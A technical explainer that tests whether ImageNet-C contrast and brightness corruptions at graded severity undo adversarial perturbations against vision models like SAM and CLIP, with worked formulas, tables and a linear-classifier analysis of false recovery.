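# Do contrast and brightness changes remove adversarial perturbations? Image corruption as a defence at graded severity

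## What is an adversarial example, and how could changing the image first undo it?

An adversarial example is an image to which someone has added a small perturbation so that a vision model gets it wrong. People usually don't notice the perturbation. A photo of a washing machine still looks like one, but the model labels it as something else. The same photo without the perturbation is called the clean image. The name "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made a deep network misclassify images by searching for the tiny change that most increased its prediction error. The same change could also cause errors in a second network trained on different images.

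Adversarial examples are dangerous because their perturbations are found by searching for changes that cause errors. Random noise also alters every pixel, but models still classify noisy images fairly well. They misclassify adversarial examples far more often, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial perturbation.

One defence that needs relatively little computation is to alter the image again before it reaches the model, for instance by lowering its contrast or raising its brightness, at a strength chosen from a five-level scale. This second change is meant to disrupt the perturbation while leaving the picture recognisable.

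### The perturbation and its budget

In the usual 8-bit format, each pixel of a digital image has a red, a green and a blue value, each a whole number from 0 to 255. The perturbation budget is the most the attacker may change any of these values, and researchers write it as a fraction of the full range. With a budget of 10/255, the attacker may change a value of 120 to anything from 110 to 130. A value of 250 can fall to 240 but rise only to 255. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, enforced such a limit by clipping, which meant moving any value beyond the limit to the nearest permitted one after each step of the attack.

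The budget limits the size of each change but not the number of changes, so the attacker can alter every value in the image at once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed why that is enough. Suppose some part of a model computes a weighted sum of the pixel values, *w·x*. Adding a perturbation *η* changes the sum by *w·η*. Now let the attacker raise each value by the full budget *ε* where its weight is positive, and lower it by *ε* where the weight is negative. Every term then pushes the sum in the same direction, and the total shift is

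*ε* × *m* × *n*,

where *m* is the average size of a weight and *n* is the number of values. An image of 1024 by 1024 pixels has about 3.1 million values. With pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a budget of 10/255 shifts the sum by roughly 123,000 times the average weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights were equally large, the typical shift from random changes would be only about 70 times the weight.

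Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not simple weighted sums, behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the model's error, then moves the value by the whole budget in that direction. Kurakin and colleagues repeated the calculation in many small steps, clipping after each one, which produces finer perturbations.

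Most attacks compute a new perturbation for every image. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that works on many different images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such patterns by going through 10,000 training images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern failed to fool the network on an image, they added the smallest extra change that altered the predicted label, then trimmed the result to stay within a limit of 10 on the 0–255 scale. The finished patterns changed the predicted label on 78% to 94% of 50,000 other images, depending on the network. An attacker who has such a pattern can attack a new image by adding the pattern to it, without further access to the model.

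### Two models that turn images into something other than a fixed label

The early experiments were attacks on classifiers that label each image from a fixed list. Two later models work differently, which affects both what an attack does to them and how to measure the damage.

The Segment Anything Model (SAM), from Meta AI, outlines objects. A user supplies an image and a prompt, typically a point on the object or a box around it, and SAM returns a mask, the set of pixels that belong to the object. *Segment Anything* (Kirillov, Mintun and colleagues, 2023) describes an image encoder that turns the picture into an embedding, an array of numbers that summarises its content, and a small prompt encoder that does the same for the point or box. A mask decoder combines the two and gives each pixel a score for how likely it is to be part of the object. Pixels that score above zero form the mask.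 A single point can be ambiguous, since a click on a shirt may mean the shirt or the person wearing it, so SAM can offer three masks, ranked by its estimate of their quality. SAM computes the image embedding once and reuses it for every prompt, so a perturbation that spoils the embedding can spoil the mask for any later click on the same picture. Later versions of SAM have largely kept this way of handling prompts, according to the survey *Prompt Engineering in Segment Anything Model* (2025).

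The usual score for masks is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. Suppose the true mask covers 100 pixels, the predicted mask covers 80, and they share 60. Together they cover 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 pixels, so the intersection over union is 60/120, or 50%. If a second prediction scores 90%, the mIoU over the two is 70%. Scores range from 0 for a mask that misses the object entirely to 100% for a perfect mask. *DarkSAM* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2024), a paper on universal perturbations against SAM, measured SAM's mIoU on clean images from the scene dataset ADE20K as 65.39% with a point prompt and 74.59% with a box prompt. Part of the shortfall with points comes from the ambiguity just described, because SAM may return a sensible mask of the shirt when the dataset's answer is the person. Any loss from an attack should be measured from such a baseline, and a strong attack can bring the score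 close to zero.

CLIP, from OpenAI, matches images with text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, so that an image and its text would get similar embeddings. To classify a picture, the user writes a short sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a dog." CLIP embeds the picture and each sentence, then picks the sentence whose embedding is closest in direction to the picture's, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them (1 when the directions are the same). CLIP is a zero-shot classifier because the user specifies the classes only as text, without training it on them.

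CLIP divides the cosines by a small constant, typically 0.01, before turning them into probabilities, and this magnifies narrow gaps. Suppose there are only two classes, and the picture's cosine is 0.28 with the dog sentence and 0.25 with the cat sentence. The division turns the gap of 0.03 into 3, so "dog" gets about 95% of the probability. An attacker can change the answer to "cat" without altering the text by turning the image embedding far enough to make the cat cosine the larger one.

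### The case for altering the image again

A preprocessing defence changes every input image before the model receives it and leaves the model as it is. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) write the model's usual prediction from an attacked image *x′* as *h*(*x′*), and its prediction with the defence in place as *h*(*g*(*x′*)), where *g* is the transformation. Their choices for *g* included JPEG compression, cropping, and rebuilding the picture from patches of clean images. They wrote that *g* would ideally be complicated and perhaps random, so that an attacker could not easily work around it. Contrast and brightness changes are very far from that ideal, since each is a short formula that gives the same result every time.

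Changing the image first takes far less computation than retraining the model, which matters most for large pretrained models. Radford and colleagues needed 12 days on 256 graphics processors, or about 3,000 processor-days, to train their largest Vision Transformer version of CLIP. Few users of the model could repeat that to make it more robust. Fine-tuning the finished model on attacked images takes less computation, but still a lot, and it can make the model less accurate on clean images. Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, compared ordinary CLIP with three versions that other researchers had fine-tuned in this way. Across 13 datasets, ordinary CLIP classified 62.57% of clean images correctly on average, while the fine-tuned versions managed between 35.63% and 46.50%. Accuracy on attacked images at a budget of 4/255 rose from 0.11% to between 4.14% and 9.87%. All three had been fine-tuned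 on one small dataset, Tiny ImageNet, so fine-tuning on broader data might do better, but it would take more computation. A contrast change needs no training and leaves the model's weights alone, and users can add it in front of SAM or CLIP with a few lines of code and easily remove it later.

A quick change to the image helps only if it disrupts the perturbation. It might, because perturbations seem fragile. The attacker has tuned millions of small changes to work together on one exact set of pixel values. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that some perturbations might depend on "subtle, fine co-adaptation of exact pixel values", which ordinary variation in lighting or camera angle could disrupt. Su and Balogh likewise cite earlier findings that attacks are highly sensitive to flips, rotations and colour shifts, whereas CLIP's embeddings of ordinary images stay fairly stable under them. If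 the same is true of contrast and brightness, a duller or brighter copy of an attacked dog photo would still show the dog, but the attack would no longer work.

The fragility argument is more plausible for perturbations made for a single image than for universal ones. A universal perturbation fools a network on tens of thousands of different photos, some dark and some bright, so it cannot depend very closely on the exact pixel values of any one of them. Even for single-image perturbations, the argument is a conjecture that needs testing.

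### Four scores, and two kinds of attacker

A fair test needs four scores: one for clean images and one for attacked images, each with and without the corruption. (A corruption is a standard image degradation, such as reduced contrast, noise or blur.) For SAM the score is mIoU, and for CLIP it is the share of images classified correctly. Su and Balogh's experiments supply a complete set for a related defence, which averages CLIP's predictions over flipped and cropped copies of the image. These are averages over the same 13 datasets, with attacks at 4/255:

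| | Without the image changes | With the image changes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 62.57% | 62.96% |
| Attacked images | 0.11% | 8.63% |

The attack lowered CLIP's accuracy by about 62.5 percentage points. The image changes recovered about 8.5 of those points and did not lower accuracy on clean images.

The score on clean images with the corruption is the easiest to leave out, but the attacked score is hard to interpret without it. For example, a model might get 75% of clean images and 5% of attacked ones right, and a strong contrast reduction might raise the attacked score to 40%. If clean images with the same reduction score 42%, the perturbation now has little effect, and most of the remaining drop in accuracy comes from the loss of contrast. A milder reduction might then do better. If the clean images score 74%, the reduction is nearly harmless, but the perturbation still lowers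 accuracy by 34 points.

All these numbers also depend on what the attacker knew. An unaware attacker optimises the perturbation without knowing about the preprocessing defence, but may know the model fully. Guo and colleagues call this setting "gray-box". An aware attacker knows the defence and accounts for it when optimising the perturbation. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, and most of the research literature call this an adaptive attack.

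## What do the contrast and brightness corruptions do at each severity level?

The five-level scale comes from ImageNet-C, a benchmark for image classifiers introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions, each at five strengths, to every validation photo in ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Brightness is in the weather group because daylight varies, and contrast is in the digital group, along with JPEG compression.

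Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure how often a classifier errs on the kinds of bad photo it might meet in ordinary use, an average-case question they distinguished from worst-case adversarial robustness. They did not design the corruptions to remove adversarial perturbations. A preprocessing defence that borrows their severity scale needs levels that cause hardly any errors on clean images, whereas a benchmark needs levels that do cause errors.

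The original functions expect colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, rewrote them to accept images of any size so that they could test object detectors on street scenes and other photos of varying shape. The detectors kept only 30–60% of their original performance on corrupted images. They released the rewritten functions as a Python package called imagecorruptions, which also handles greyscale images, according to its PyPI page. Because the package accepts any image size, users can also apply it to images before passing them to SAM.

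ImageNet-C has four extra corruptions, one for each group, and imagecorruptions includes them too. Speckle noise adds random variation that tends to be larger where the image is brighter. Gaussian blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours. Spatter covers parts of the picture with splashes of water or mud, and saturate makes the colours weaker or stronger. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied these four for tuning models, so that researchers could keep the main 15 for the final test. Studies that use both sets count 19 corruptions.

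### The two formulas

Both functions first rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1. The contrast function then computes the mean *μ* of each colour channel over the whole image, and replaces every value *x* in that channel with

*μ* + *c* × (*x* − *μ*).

With *c* = 1 nothing would change, and with *c* = 0 the whole image would become one flat colour. At *c* = 0.4, every value keeps 40% of its distance from the mean. The function then clips values to the permitted range, but this never has any effect because each new value lies between the old value and the mean. The mean comes from the image itself, so the same mid-grey pixel gets lighter in a bright photo and darker in a dark one.

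The brightness function first converts each pixel to hue, saturation and value. Value, *V*, is simply the largest of the pixel's red, green and blue numbers. The function adds *c* to it and cuts off anything above 1:

*V′* = min(*V* + *c*, 1).

It then converts the pixel back to red, green and blue. Hue and saturation stay the same, so the ratios between the three channels do too, and the operation multiplies each channel by *V′*/*V*. This adds *c* to every channel of a grey pixel, but less than *c* to the weaker channels of a coloured one.

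The constants below come from the source code of yamle, a Python library that adapts the original functions to several image sizes. The first two columns of constants are those used in ImageNet-C. The last two are for images of 32 pixels or less, such as those in CIFAR-10, a set of thumbnails in ten classes.

| Level | Contrast *c* | Brightness *c* | Contrast *c*, small images | Brightness *c*, small images |
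|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

A lower *c* means a stronger contrast corruption, while a higher *c* means a stronger brightness corruption.

Level 0 means no corruption, and the documentation on PyPI's *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions* page permits any severity from 0 to 5. But calling one of yamle's functions with severity 0 would apply level 5, because the functions look up the constant at position "severity minus 1" in a list, and Python treats position −1 as the last item. Skipping the function is a safer way to get an uncorrupted baseline.

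Take an orange pixel with red, green and blue values of 200, 120 and 40, in a photo whose channel means are 120, 110 and 100. On the 0–255 scale, the ImageNet-C constants change it as follows:

| Level | After the contrast corruption | After the brightness corruption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200, 120, 40 | 200, 120, 40 |
| 1 | 152, 114, 76 | 225.5, 135.3, 45.1 |
| 2 | 144, 113, 82 | 251, 150.6, 50.2 |
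| 3 | 136, 112, 88 | 255, 153, 51 |
| 4 | 128, 111, 94 | 255, 153, 51 |
| 5 | 124, 110.5, 97 | 255, 153, 51 |

Under the contrast corruption, the orange pixel fades towards the photo's average colour, a dull brown. By far the largest change is from no corruption to level 1. Under the brightness corruption, the pixel becomes a lighter orange, then stops changing at level 3 because its red value has reached the maximum. A pixel half as bright, at 100, 60 and 20, would keep changing through level 5, where it would reach 227.5, 136.5 and 45.5.

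The two corruptions also lose information in different ways. At brightness level 5, every grey pixel of 128 or above turns pure white, so any detail in a pale sky or a white shirt disappears. The contrast corruption keeps these differences but makes them smaller. Two grey pixels at 190 and 220 are 30 apart in the original, 12 apart at level 1 and only 1.5 apart at level 5. Anyone who knew *c* could recover the original exactly if the values weren't rounded. The imagecorruptions package rounds every value down to a whole number, as shown in the source code of imgaug, an image library that wraps the package. At contrast level 5, a channel's full range of 255 shrinks to less than 13, which leaves only about 13 distinct values. The contrast corruption shrinks an adversarial perturbation by the same factor as the differences between the image's own pixels.

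### Equal levels are not equally strong

Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that their corruptions "can range from negligible to pulverizing". They gave no rule for setting the constants or for matching levels across corruptions. They expected some corruptions to be harder than others, and adjusted for this when scoring a model by dividing its errors by those of AlexNet, an early deep classifier.

The contrast corruption raised AlexNet's error far more than the brightness corruption did. AlexNet misclassified 43.5% of clean images. Averaged over the five severity levels, it misclassified 56.5% of images with the brightness corruption and 85.3% with the contrast corruption. Brightness therefore added 13 percentage points of error and contrast about 42. The gap was similar for ResNet-50, a later and more accurate classifier, for which the published scores work out at roughly 8 extra points for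 brightness and 37 for contrast.

It would be natural to guess that the contrast corruption simply changes the pixels more, but at the higher levels it changes them less. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, applied ImageNet-C's corruptions to photos from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, and measured how far each level moved the image from the original. One of their measures was the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR:

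PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 / *r*),

where *r* is the root-mean-square difference between the two images' pixel values. A lower PSNR means a bigger change. Another measure, LPIPS, compares the features that a neural network computes from the two images, and a higher score means a bigger change.

| Level | Contrast, PSNR (dB) | Brightness, PSNR (dB) | Contrast, LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.9 | 21.7 | 0.171 |
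| 2 | 15.6 | 16.0 | 0.242 |
| 3 | 14.4 | 12.9 | 0.339 |
| 4 | 13.4 | 10.8 | 0.489 |
| 5 | 12.9 | 9.4 | 0.598 |

By PSNR, brightness at level 3 changes an image about as much as contrast at level 5. Both move a typical pixel value by about 58 on the 0–255 scale, but contrast harms classifiers much more on average. This is probably because classifiers need the differences between neighbouring pixels to find edges and textures. The contrast corruption shrinks all of these differences, while a brightness increase preserves most of them, except where pixel values reach the maximum.

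The contrast column also provides a check on the formula. If every pixel value keeps a share *c* of its distance from the mean, the root-mean-square change is (1 − *c*) times the standard deviation of the pixel values. Lowering *c* from 0.4 to 0.05 should then reduce the PSNR by 20 × log₁₀(0.95/0.6), or 3.99 dB, which is the drop Becker and colleagues measured. The steps in between also match, so their version of the corruption must have used the same constants.

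The steps within one corruption are also unequal, and which step is largest depends on the measure. For contrast, the step from level 4 to level 5 is the smallest of the four by PSNR, yet it halves the remaining contrast, while the step from level 1 to level 2 removes only a quarter of it. By LPIPS, the largest step is from level 3 to level 4. Accuracy also falls unevenly. *PRIME* (2021), a paper on making classifiers more robust, reports the accuracy of an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 images, averaged over the corruptions. It was 95.0% on clean images and 87.4%, 81.7%, 75.7%, 68.3% and 56.7% at levels 1 to 5. The drop from level 4 to level 5 was 11.6 points, about twice the 5.7-point drop from level 1 to level 2.

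For some of the other corruptions, a higher level doesn't always mean more of the same change. In yamle's code, saturate weakens colours at levels 1 and 2 and strengthens them from level 3 onwards. Becker and colleagues measured a PSNR of 22.9 dB at level 1, 20.8 at level 2 and 22.9 again at level 3, so level 3 is closer to the original than level 2 is. Spatter adds water at levels 1 to 3 and mud at levels 4 and 5. If a model's score under either corruption rises or falls suddenly partway through the scale, the cause may just be that the corruption has started doing something different.

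The same severity level also uses different constants in different datasets. Contrast level 3 on CIFAR-10 images has the same constant, 0.4, as level 1 on ImageNet images, and brightness level 5 on CIFAR-10 matches level 3 on ImageNet. For these two corruptions, 64-pixel images, as in Tiny ImageNet, use the same constants as full-size ImageNet images. A result such as "level 3 contrast had little effect" is therefore hard to use without the value of *c*.

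There is a smaller difference between stored and freshly computed images, because Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEGs. A stored "contrast" image has therefore been changed by both the contrast corruption and the compression. The dataset's README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, strongly recommends testing classifiers on the stored files so that everyone uses identical images. A defence can't use them because it has to corrupt each incoming image itself. The stored files would also be a poor substitute because JPEG compression is one of the defences that Guo and colleagues tried.

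Other packages may use the same level numbers for different operations. Becker and colleagues also measured a set of distortions made for research on image quality. At level 1, that set's "brighten" function gave a PSNR of 29.3 dB, compared with 21.7 dB for ImageNet-C's brightness corruption. Its "linear contrast change" gave 37.4 dB at level 3, which is almost no change, and 0.9 dB at level 4, which is near-total destruction. These erratic figures look like a fault in the code or the measurement, but a user who ran the function without looking at the images would not notice the problem.

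### What the scale leaves out

ImageNet-C's contrast corruption only lowers contrast, and its brightness corruption only raises brightness. Hendrycks and Dietterich noted that contrast "can be high or low" depending on the lighting and the object, but raising it would take a *c* above 1, which no severity level uses. Some toolboxes, such as the AI Verify package described on piwheels' *aiverify-digital-corruptions* page, can raise or lower both contrast and brightness. A test that uses only the ImageNet-C scale can't show whether a darker or higher-contrast copy of an attacked image would have been easier for the model to classify.

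The lack of mild contrast levels is probably a bigger problem for a defence. Level 1 on the ImageNet-C scale already removes 60% of the contrast, but a cautious defender would try a slight reduction first. The small-image version starts by removing 25%. Brightness is better covered at the mild end, since level 1 adds only a tenth of the range.

Level 5 may be of little use for some corruptions. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer the internal representations of image models, omits it because the damage often hides the object the model is supposed to recognise. Its tests also show that severity levels aren't equivalent even between two kinds of noise. CLIP's accuracy fell visibly from level 3 under Gaussian noise but only from level 4 under shot noise, which imitates the randomness of light.

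### Setting levels by measurement

Recent benchmarks have tried to tie the severity levels to something measurable. *AegisBench* (2026), which tests models that detect people in aerial search-and-rescue photos, pairs each corruption with an image statistic. The statistic's average over 20 fixed photos must move in one direction from level 1 to level 3, and eight of the nine corruptions passed this check directly. A check on colour strength would have caught the reversal in saturate. *AegisBench* also scales lengths measured in pixels, such as the length of a blur, to the size of the image. Yamle's code instead uses a 6-pixel Gaussian blur at level 5 for any image above 64 pixels, so the blur is much weaker relative to the image in a large photo than in a small one. Contrast and brightness don't need scaling because their formulas contain no lengths.

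This kind of calibration orders the levels within one corruption but doesn't make level 3 of one corruption equal to level 3 of another. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, uses a fairly elaborate procedure that includes matching artificial rain and snow to photos of real weather. Even so, its three levels only rank strength within each corruption, and the paper explicitly does not treat them as equally strong or difficult across corruptions. Becker and colleagues likewise keep the existing levels and report the measured change next to each one. They warn that these measurements describe the image and don't predict how hard it will be for a model, and the comparison of contrast with brightness supports this.

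Another option is to use many more levels or to vary the strength continuously. *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) uses 20 levels for its own set of corruptions. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) draws the strength at random to cover the full range of visual change that a corruption can produce. For the contrast corruption, this kind of sampling would include the values between *c* = 1 and *c* = 0.4 that ImageNet-C skips.

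Mu and Gilmer (2019) instead set the strength by its effect on models in *MNIST-C*, a benchmark built from MNIST's small images of handwritten digits. They tuned each of 31 corruptions to a single level that made models err but left the digit readable, which they checked by eye. They then kept 15, avoiding corruptions that looked alike or affected the models in much the same way. The final set includes brightness but not contrast, though they released the code for contrast. A simple network that classified 99.22% of clean digits correctly averaged 91.21% across the benchmark.

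A defence should preserve the image's content, as this rule requires, but it should also keep the model working, so the best level for a defence is one that Mu and Gilmer would have rejected as too easy. Their results also show that whether a level is mild depends on the model. Under the brightness corruption, the simple network still got 97.32% of digits right, while three networks trained to resist adversarial attacks got 44.64%, 31.03% and 10.36%. The last of these is about what guessing among ten digits would achieve. Mu and Gilmer cite an earlier finding that one such network works by treating every pixel as either black or white, with the threshold at about half brightness. A large enough brightness increase could push the black background over that threshold. MNIST digits are much simpler than photos, but a brightness level that hardly affects ordinary CLIP might still do more damage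 to a version fine-tuned on attacked images.

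## Why can a perturbation survive a change of contrast or brightness?

A contrast or brightness change can alter every pixel of an attacked image without stopping the attack, because it changes the picture and the perturbation in much the same way. The formulas in the ImageNet-C code determine how much of the perturbation remains after each change, and a linear classifier can be used to show how that affects the label. These calculations only partly match the behaviour of deep networks.

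### Lower contrast shrinks the picture too

Call the clean image *x* and the perturbation *δ*, so that the attacked image is *x* + *δ*. In a colour channel with mean *μ*, the contrast corruption turns the clean image into

*μ* + *c*(*x* − *μ*).

Adding the perturbation also moves the mean, to *μ* + mean(*δ*), so the attacked image becomes

*μ* + mean(*δ*) + *c*(*x* + *δ* − *μ* − mean(*δ*)).

The difference between the two corrupted images is

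*cδ* + (1 − *c*) × mean(*δ*).

The term *cδ* is the original perturbation scaled by *c*. The other term is the same for every pixel in the channel, so it only makes the whole channel slightly lighter or darker. It is small if the attacker raises about as many values as they lower. For example, if they raise 55% of the values by 10 and lower the other 45% by 10, the mean change is 1, and at *c* = 0.4 this term is 0.6 on the 0–255 scale.

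A change of 10/255 therefore becomes 4/255 at severity level 1, where *c* = 0.4, and 0.5/255 at level 5, where *c* = 0.05. But the contrast of the picture itself shrinks by the same factor, so a perturbation a third the size of an edge in the photo stays a third the size of that edge at every level.

At a budget of 10/255, the pattern of raised and lowered pixels survives rounding even at level 5, where the contrast corruption shrinks the perturbation to half a grey level. Yamle's functions return unrounded values, but the imagecorruptions package rounds down. Suppose the corruption would take a clean pixel to 100.3. If the attacker raised that pixel, it lands on 100.8 and rounds down to 100. If they lowered it, it lands on 99.8 and rounds down to 99. Starting from 100.7 instead, the two results are 101 and 100. A raised pixel always ends up exactly one level above where it would be if lowered,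 because two numbers that are 1 apart stay 1 apart when rounded down.

Rounding matters more for smaller budgets. At 4/255, level 5 leaves raised and lowered pixels only 0.4 apart. About 40% of the time they round to whole numbers that differ by 1, and the rest of the time they round to the same number. The average gap is still 0.4, but the pattern is now patchy, so in a flat area of sky it may vanish or come out at more than twice the average strength. Rounding at this level is a crude way to remove a perturbation because it affects faint details of the picture in the same way.

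### Higher brightness can enlarge the perturbation

The brightness corruption raises a pixel's largest channel, *V*, by *c* and scales the other two channels by the same ratio. As long as *V* + *c* stays below 1, the effect on a perturbation depends on which channel the attacker changed:

- A change in the largest channel comes through at its original size. It also pushes the other two channels slightly the other way, because it alters the ratio.
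- A change in another channel alone grows by a factor of (*V* + *c*)/*V*. With *V* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.3 (level 3), the factor is 1.6, so a change of 10/255 becomes 16/255.
- An equal change to all three channels of a grey pixel comes through at its original size.

The corruption can therefore enlarge a perturbation beyond the attacker's budget, and the effect is strongest in dark areas. With *V* = 0.2, the perturbation grows by a factor of 2.5 at level 3. Colour differences in the clean picture grow by the same factor, so the perturbation does not become larger relative to them.

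Clipping starts when *V* + *c* reaches 1. The largest channel then becomes 1, and the other two are divided by *V*. This removes differences in brightness, whether from the photo or the attacker, but keeps differences in colour. For example, an attacker might change a light grey pixel with all three channels at 0.8 by raising red by 0.04 and lowering green and blue by 0.04 (about 10/255). At level 3, the clean pixel turns pure white, while the attacked pixel becomes 1, 0.905 and 0.905, a very faint pink. The gap between red and the other channels grows from 0.08 to 0.095.

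An attacker who moves each colour channel up or down by the full budget has eight combinations for each pixel. On a grey pixel that clips, six of these leave a tint, and the exceptions are moving all three channels up or all three down. Clipping may therefore help the attacker in some areas. On a white shirt, for example, it removes the shading but leaves most of the perturbation.

### A linear classifier

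Take a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the pixel values and adds a constant *b*, called the bias. A positive score means "dog" and a negative one means "cat". Suppose the weights *w* in each colour channel sum to zero, so that adding the same amount to every pixel has no effect. The channel means then drop out, and the score of an attacked image after the contrast corruption is

*c*(*w·x* + *w·δ*) + *b*.

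Let *b* = 0.1. Suppose a dog photo has *w·x* = 2 and the attacker's perturbation has *w·δ* = −3. The last column is for a clean cat photo with *w·x* = −1.5.

| Level | *c* | Clean dog | Attacked dog | Clean cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.1 | −0.9 | −1.4 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.2 | −0.35 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.2 | +0.05 | +0.025 |

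At levels 1 to 3 the classifier still labels the attacked dog "cat", although by a smaller margin. At level 5 it labels the attacked dog correctly, but it also labels the clean cat "dog". The contrast corruption has shrunk everything that depends on the image to a twentieth of its size but left the bias unchanged, so the bias determines the label of any image whose weighted sum lies between −2 and 2.

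This recovery is false, because the classifier's label no longer depends on the picture. If the attacker pushed the cat's weighted sum from −1.5 to +1.5, the classifier would label it "dog" at every level. On a test set of half such dogs and half such cats, accuracy on attacked images would rise from 0% without the corruption to 50% at level 5, the same as guessing. Accuracy on clean images at level 5 would also be 50%, which reveals the problem. With a bias of −0.1, the attacked dog would not recover at any level.

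A contrast change can't produce a true recovery here, because multiplying *w·x* + *w·δ* by a positive number can't change its sign. A brightness change has even less effect on grey images, where it adds the same amount to every pixel and leaves the scores exactly as they are at level 0 until some pixels clip.

### How much of this holds for deep networks?

Deep networks without biases behave like the linear example. Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, proved that multiplying such a network's input by any positive number never changes the label. Convolutions, pooling and ReLU (an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero) all scale their output by the same factor as their input, so every class's score changes by that factor and the ranking stays the same. This also applies to attacked images, so one that fools the network would still fool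 it with every pixel value multiplied by a twentieth.

Their experiments on clean images also show the effect of biases. A version of ResNet-50 without biases classified 73.82% of ImageNet photos correctly at every multiplier from 1 down to 0.0001. The ordinary version started at 75.37% but fell to 47.27% at 0.1, 21.81% at 0.05 and 0.10% at 0.001, which is chance for 1,000 classes. These multipliers shrink an image towards black, while the ImageNet-C contrast corruption shrinks it towards its own mean. The proof therefore covers the ImageNet-C corruption only if the network is also unaffected by a uniform shift in colour, as the linear classifier was.

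The effect of a contrast change depends partly on a network's normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers inside it. Batch normalisation uses averages collected during training, so it subtracts the same constants from a faint image as from a vivid one. Geng and colleagues showed that this breaks their proof. Layer normalisation calculates the mean and spread separately for each input, and *Layer Normalization* (2016) shows that rescaling a single input therefore has no effect on the prediction. A network that cancels a loss of contrast this way restores both the picture and the perturbation to full strength. Vision Transformers, the type of network used in SAM's encoder and the largest versions of CLIP, have layer normalisation, but they also add information about position that doesn't fade with the image, so the cancellation isn't exact.

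Networks can also learn to classify low-contrast images. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2019), in *Manifestation of Image Contrast in Deep Networks*, reduced the contrast of clean ImageNet photos by shrinking them towards mid-grey. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 74% at full contrast to 40% at 15% contrast and 7% at 5%. InceptionV3, another classifier, was still 49% accurate at 5% contrast. But after brief fine-tuning on photos with randomly reduced contrast, ResNet-50 reached 71% at 5% contrast and remained as accurate as before at full contrast. When they trained several architectures from scratch under identical conditions, exposure to varied contrast made the most difference and architecture made little.

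A network that gives clean photos the same label at high and low contrast will probably do the same for attacked photos, although Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner did not test this. That would be a problem for a defender, who needs lower contrast to change the label of an attacked photo but not of a clean one.

A loss of contrast can in principle weaken a perturbation more than it weakens the picture, because deep networks aren't linear. A ReLU network acts as a weighted sum plus a bias only as long as the same internal units stay active. In a network with biases, a loss of contrast can switch some units on or off, which changes the weights in that sum. The attacker tuned the perturbation to the old weights, so its contribution might fall from −3 to −1 while the picture's stayed near 2, which would be a genuine recovery. This example doesn't show how often that happens. It is less likely with a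 universal perturbation, which already works under many different sets of weights.

False recovery probably carries over too. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as images became less like the training data, predictions often drifted towards a constant, close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the image. The signal from the image shrank in the later layers until the biases largely determined the output. They saw the same trend in small networks with batch or layer normalisation, using rotated and noisy images. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) calls this kind of failure in some ways more dangerous than an obviously wild answer, because a plausible constant arouses less suspicion.

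Attacked images were an exception. When Kang and colleagues applied the fast gradient sign method to handwritten digits, the signal inside the network grew and the predictions moved away from the constant. They did not test attacked images that had also been faded, where the perturbation strengthens the signal but the corruption may weaken it. False recovery is also much more misleading in tests with few classes, because a constant answer can score 50% with two equally common classes but only 0.1% with 1,000.

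### Blur, JPEG and noise treat fine detail differently

Any image can be split into patterns of different spatial frequency. Low frequencies are gradual changes, such as a sky darkening towards the top, and high frequencies are changes from one pixel to the next. The contrast corruption multiplies all of these patterns by *c* but leaves the overall mean unchanged. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) measured the change that each corruption makes to CIFAR-10 images and found that contrast changes are concentrated in the low frequencies. This follows from the formula, because most of the content of natural images is at low frequencies.

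Blur weakens high frequencies far more than low ones. Yamle's Gaussian blur at level 1 spreads each pixel over its neighbours with a standard deviation of one pixel. Stripes that alternate from one pixel to the next keep less than 2% of their strength, while a pattern that repeats every 20 pixels keeps about 95%. In the linear example, a blur might reduce the perturbation's contribution from −3 to −0.5 and the dog's contribution from 2 to 1.8. The score would then be 1.8 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.4, a true recovery.

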